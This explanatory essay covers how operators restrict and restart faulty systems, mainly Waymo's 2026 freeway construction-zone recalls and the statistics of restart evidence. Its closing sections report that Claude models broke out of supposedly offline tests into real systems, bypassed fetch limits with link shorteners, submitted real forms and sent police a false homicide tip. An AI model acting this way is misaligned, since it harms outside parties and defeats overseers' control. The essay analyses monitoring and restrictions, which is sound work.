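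The hospital can check this in its records. Suppose the model ranked 20 of 400 young children too low, and 3 of 6,000 other patients. Sending the children to a nurse would prevent 20 of the 23 errors and affect only about 6% of patients. If the hospital's computer has no age recorded for one child in ten, about two of those 20 errors will still occur. The hospital must then decide whether the five remaining errors would justify stopping the model entirely, by weighing the consequences and probabilities as it would for any other threshold.

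Operators can easily make the mistake of restricting only the part of a service where the first few cases appeared. A company that sees a fault in its cars in one city may restrict service only there, even though its cars elsewhere run the same software.

A restriction also fails if it relies on the faulty part of the system. A robotaxi that does not recognise roadworks cannot follow a rule to avoid them. The company has to locate the roadworks from other information, such as a list of planned closures, or exclude a larger category that the car does recognise, such as all freeways. An effective restriction therefore often covers much more than the situations the fault affects.

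Unlike the location of a freeway, some conditions change too fast for a restriction to keep up. A dry road, for example, can flood in minutes. In May 2026 Waymo recalled about 3,800 robotaxis because, on faster roads, they might slow down for a flooded lane but not stop, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a filing with the US road safety regulator. As a stopgap, Waymo had tightened its weather limits and updated its maps, and NHTSA notes that every affected car had this update by April 20. A month later an empty Waymo car stopped in flood water in Atlanta, and the company paused its whole service there, as Roy and Gomes reported in *Waymo suspends freeway rides, pauses Atlanta operations amid safety fixes* (2026).

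### Waymo's freeway restrictions in 2026

Waymo had a separate problem with construction zones on freeways. It began offering passengers freeway rides in California in November 2025. A year later, it offered them in five of its 13 operating areas, as Aguilar Prieto reported in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026).

Waymo gave its own account of April to June in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The main source for November is Kelety's Associated Press report, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026). The late July date comes from Sataua's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026).

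| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April 11 and 19 | Waymo cars in Phoenix drive past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones, once on the 11th and five times on the 19th |
| From April 20 | Waymo's Field Safety Committee reviews the six entries and restricts freeway driving |
| May 18 | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drive between cones into lanes with active construction |
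| May 19 | The committee restricts freeway driving again |
| June 8 | Waymo's Safety Board decides to recall 3,871 cars |
| June 16 to 29 | Waymo installs new software |
| June 25 | Waymo begins to resume freeway operations |
| Late July | Freeway rides gradually return |
| November 5 | Three cars enter an active closure on US Route 101 |
| November 6 | A car tries to pass police vehicles that are slowing traffic |
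| November 11 | California bans Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, and Waymo suspends freeway rides everywhere |

After April 11, Waymo knew its software could miss a closure sign but not how often. It could reasonably keep the service running while it checked how its cars handled other planned closures. The five entries on April 19 made a restriction necessary, and the committee met the next day. According to American Bazaar (2026), the committee restricted freeway driving only in Phoenix. All six entries had happened there, and the company may have had grounds to think the closures in Phoenix were unusual. Restricting driving on every freeway would still have been safer, because a car that misses a sign in Phoenix may well miss one in Los Angeles.

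A wider restriction in April might not have prevented the entries in May. Waymo planned to lift the restriction once its cars handled closures better, and in May the cars made a partly different mistake. The software gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. At least one car had a passenger, Elliot Slade, who told reporters that the car "started freaking out" as the lanes merged (The Washington Times, 2026).

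The company made its best decision on May 19. Within a day, and before it knew the causes, it took its cars off freeways throughout the United States but continued city service. After two kinds of mistake in two cities, nobody could describe the dangerous zones precisely, but every car's map showed which roads were freeways.

The restriction also gave the Safety Board time to ask for more information on June 1 and decide on the recall a week later. The recall put the repair under federal supervision, but it did not make anyone safer that day because the cars had already been off the freeways for 20 days. NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), the regulator's reply to Waymo, requires quarterly progress reports for two years and annual reports for the next three.

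The new software was better at recognising construction zones, gave them more priority over other hazards, and slowed the car when it might be inside one. Waymo also improved its information about planned closures and let remote staff do more to help a car that had entered one. Waymo began to resume freeway operations nine days after it started installing the software and four days before the last car had it. Passengers apparently returned about a month later, perhaps because Waymo first drove the cars without them. Its filing includes no count of the construction zones that the new software had passed safely, so an outsider cannot tell from it whether the restart was premature, and the later entries don't show this either.

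In November Waymo reacted more slowly, offering freeway rides for six days after three cars entered the closure near Burlingame and stopping on the day of the ban. It had more reason to stop than in May, because the fault had returned after a repair. Potter (2026) reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the company called the episodes "largely isolated incidents". That may be right, depending on how many construction zones its cars had passed since the summer. Three cars in one closure would be alarming after 10,000 safe passages, but after a million they might mean that the repair had made the fault much rarer.

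### The dispute over the ban

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling the service an "imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept entering zones where people were working, despite changes made after May. The ban covers commercial service and driverless testing, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026). It lasts until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem. Potter adds that the department also wants proof that the cars respond reliably to emergency vehicles and other hazards.

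Waymo replied that the construction-zone entries in November caused no injuries or collisions. According to company figures reported by Sataua, its cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries over more than 270 million driverless miles than comparable human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer with serious injuries. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, cautioned that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so miles driven by older versions are an uncertain guide to the current version's safety.

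The crash record is also a weak answer to the department's concern because a car that drives through a construction zone without hitting anyone adds nothing to the crash count, however close it came. There were 13 entries in spring and three in November, apparently without a collision. Even if these 16 entries were independent trials, the chance of a collision per entry could still be as high as 17% at the usual 95% confidence level. They were not independent, since several cars made the same mistake on the same day, so the evidence is weaker still.

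A better argument against the ban is that many people will now travel the same freeways in cars with human drivers. If Waymo is as safe on freeways as its overall record suggests, the ban could cause more injuries than it prevents. That is far from certain, because most of Waymo's experience comes from city streets. Road workers also bear much of the risk, and they never chose to ride in a robotaxi.

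On balance, the ban was justified. A repair had failed to fix the fault, the possible harm was severe, and the city service, with more than half a million rides a week, could continue. Crews do much of their work at night, so banning only night driving was an alternative. It would have allowed more rides, but some closures last all day.

Waymo also suspended freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where California's order did not apply. Waymo said this was "to evaluate our performance", according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. The suspension was more cautious than its response in April. Waymo continued freeway tests with trained specialists at the wheel, which are now its main way of collecting evidence for a restart.

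### How many clean passages a restart needs

Suppose a car wrongly enters a construction zone once in every 10,000 passages, where a passage means one car driving past one zone. The company installs a repair and sends the cars out again. If the repair did nothing, the chance of *n* clean passages in a row is

$$(1 - 0.0001)^n$$

| Clean passages | Chance of this result if the repair did nothing |
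|---|---|
| 3,000 | 74% |
| 10,000 | 37% |
| 20,000 | 14% |
| 30,000 | 5% |

After about 30,000 clean passages, the company can say with 95% confidence that the rate is now below 1 in 10,000. Statisticians call this shortcut the "rule of three", because the number of clean trials needed is about three divided by the rate. If one car enters a zone during the trial, the company needs about 47,000 passages in total to reach the same conclusion.

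This assumes that the company knew the old rate well. Suppose the figure of 1 in 10,000 comes from a single entry in the first 10,000 passages, and the next 30,000 passages have none. Even if nothing had changed, there would be a 25% chance that the only entry in those 40,000 passages fell in the first quarter. To reduce that chance to 5%, the company would need 190,000 clean passages after the first 10,000.

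A lower rate may also still be too high. If the rate were just below the old one, a fleet making 10,000 passages a day would still enter almost one zone a day. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 passages without an entry.

A company can meet a mileage requirement and still have little evidence about a rare condition. California requires makers of light driverless vehicles to complete 50,000 miles in each phase of testing before they can apply to deploy them, as Fredly reported in *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). If a car meets a construction zone every 50 miles, it passes through only 1,000 of them in that distance. A fault that occurs once in 10,000 passes would have about a 90% chance of not appearing in those 1,000.

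### Why test passages can mislead

Driving past the same neat row of cones 30,000 times is a much weaker test of a repair than making 30,000 passages through different zones. Suppose 5% of the zones on real roads have confusing cones, and the fault occurs only in those zones, once in every 500 passages. The overall rate is then 1 in 10,000. If only 1% of the test zones are confusing, 30,000 passages include just 300 that could reveal the fault, and a useless repair would pass the test 55% of the time. But a company that knows which zones are difficult can test those directly, and about 1,500 passages without the fault would be enough.

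A specialist at the wheel can also make the car look better than it is. If the specialist takes control 100 yards before the cones, nobody learns whether the car would have entered the closed area. The company should count every takeover near a closure as a failure unless it can show, for example by replaying the sensor data in a simulator, that the car would have stayed out.

An AI model that recognises a test may behave better or worse than it does in use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose changed its results substantially, in opposite directions depending on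 whether the stated purpose was right or wrong.

According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in real use. The tests are therefore useful for deciding whether a repaired model is better than the old one, but less useful for predicting how often it will fail, which an operator needs to know before a restart. A test that makes a model look worse than it is may delay a restart needlessly, but the same test might make a later model look better than it is.

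### What a staged restart adds

A staged restart begins with a few cars, roads or users and expands if nothing goes wrong. Because the system is in real use, this avoids many of the problems with tests, and any remaining fault does less harm than it would in a full restart.

Suppose the repair has failed, the rate is still 1 in 10,000, and the company needs three days to notice an entry and react. A full fleet making 10,000 passages a day would enter about three more zones in that time. A twentieth of the fleet would probably enter none. But the smaller fleet would need 60 days to complete 30,000 passages, compared with three for the full fleet.

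Waymo's cars entered road closures in clusters of five, seven and three a day, perhaps because many cars used the same roads. Running fewer cars would make the clusters smaller. The company could also bar the whole fleet from a stretch of road as soon as one car entered a closure there, if the car or the remote staff detected the entry.

Before the restart, the operator should write down the conditions for each stage, including how many clean passages are needed before the fleet can expand and which events send it back a stage. If a major software update arrives partway through, at least part of the count should start again.

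### Anthropic's restriction on internet access

On July 23, 2026, Anthropic began checking past cybersecurity evaluations and found that Claude might have reached the internet during some of them. It stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations that day. In three incidents, models had broken into real computer systems during tests that were meant to be offline, because an outside partner's test environment had been left connected to the internet by mistake.

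Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company resumed cybersecurity evaluations and training that it had paused. It first built a program that blocks a model's attempt to escape a test, ends the task and alerts a person. It also isolated its riskiest tests more strongly. The cybersecurity evaluations were running again by August 31. The company had also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. It restarted most of that training but kept some parts paused until people could review them.

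Anthropic had trouble identifying the affected tests. Its first search covered about 141,000 records of tests in which it believed Claude might have had internet access. According to its paper *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), this search missed a set of tests that also had access, which included a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no other cases as serious.

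Less serious problems soon appeared outside cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) describes models that exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, and bypassed restrictions on data. Some models used link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal, but it took more than two months to discover that Claude had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide.

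Anthropic responded by cutting off live internet access for all its internal evaluations, extending an earlier restriction that had covered only cybersecurity and some other high-risk ones. Search Engine Journal reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the cutoff will last until the company confirms that its security and monitoring reliably catch such behaviour. ANI's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* adds that the company dropped some public evaluations and moved others offline. Like Waymo in April, Anthropic first restricted the area where it noticed the fault and later had to widen the restriction.

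The condition for resuming is sensible but vague, since "reliably" could mean blocking 90% of attempts or 99.99%. In the company's tests, its new blocking measures stopped every reported case, which is encouraging but doesn't show how well they would stop other attempts. New and varied cases would be better evidence. If the measures blocked all of 300 such cases, the company could say with 95% confidence that they miss fewer than about 1 in 100.

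The company announced no change to web access for customers, though the fault is not confined to evaluations. One of the reported cases came from a researcher's ordinary work, and many began with unclear or impossible tasks. Such tasks may be more common in tests, but customers also give unclear instructions. The cybersecurity evaluations did run without the safeguards that customers' models have. Cutting off customers' web access would also cause far more disruption, which may justify relying on monitoring for them.

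The cutoff also makes it harder to collect evidence for ending it, because offline tests cannot fully show how a model behaves on live websites. Realistic copies of websites can help, but they need careful isolation. In one reported case, a model submitted a real government form after the practice copy failed to load or the model accidentally closed it.
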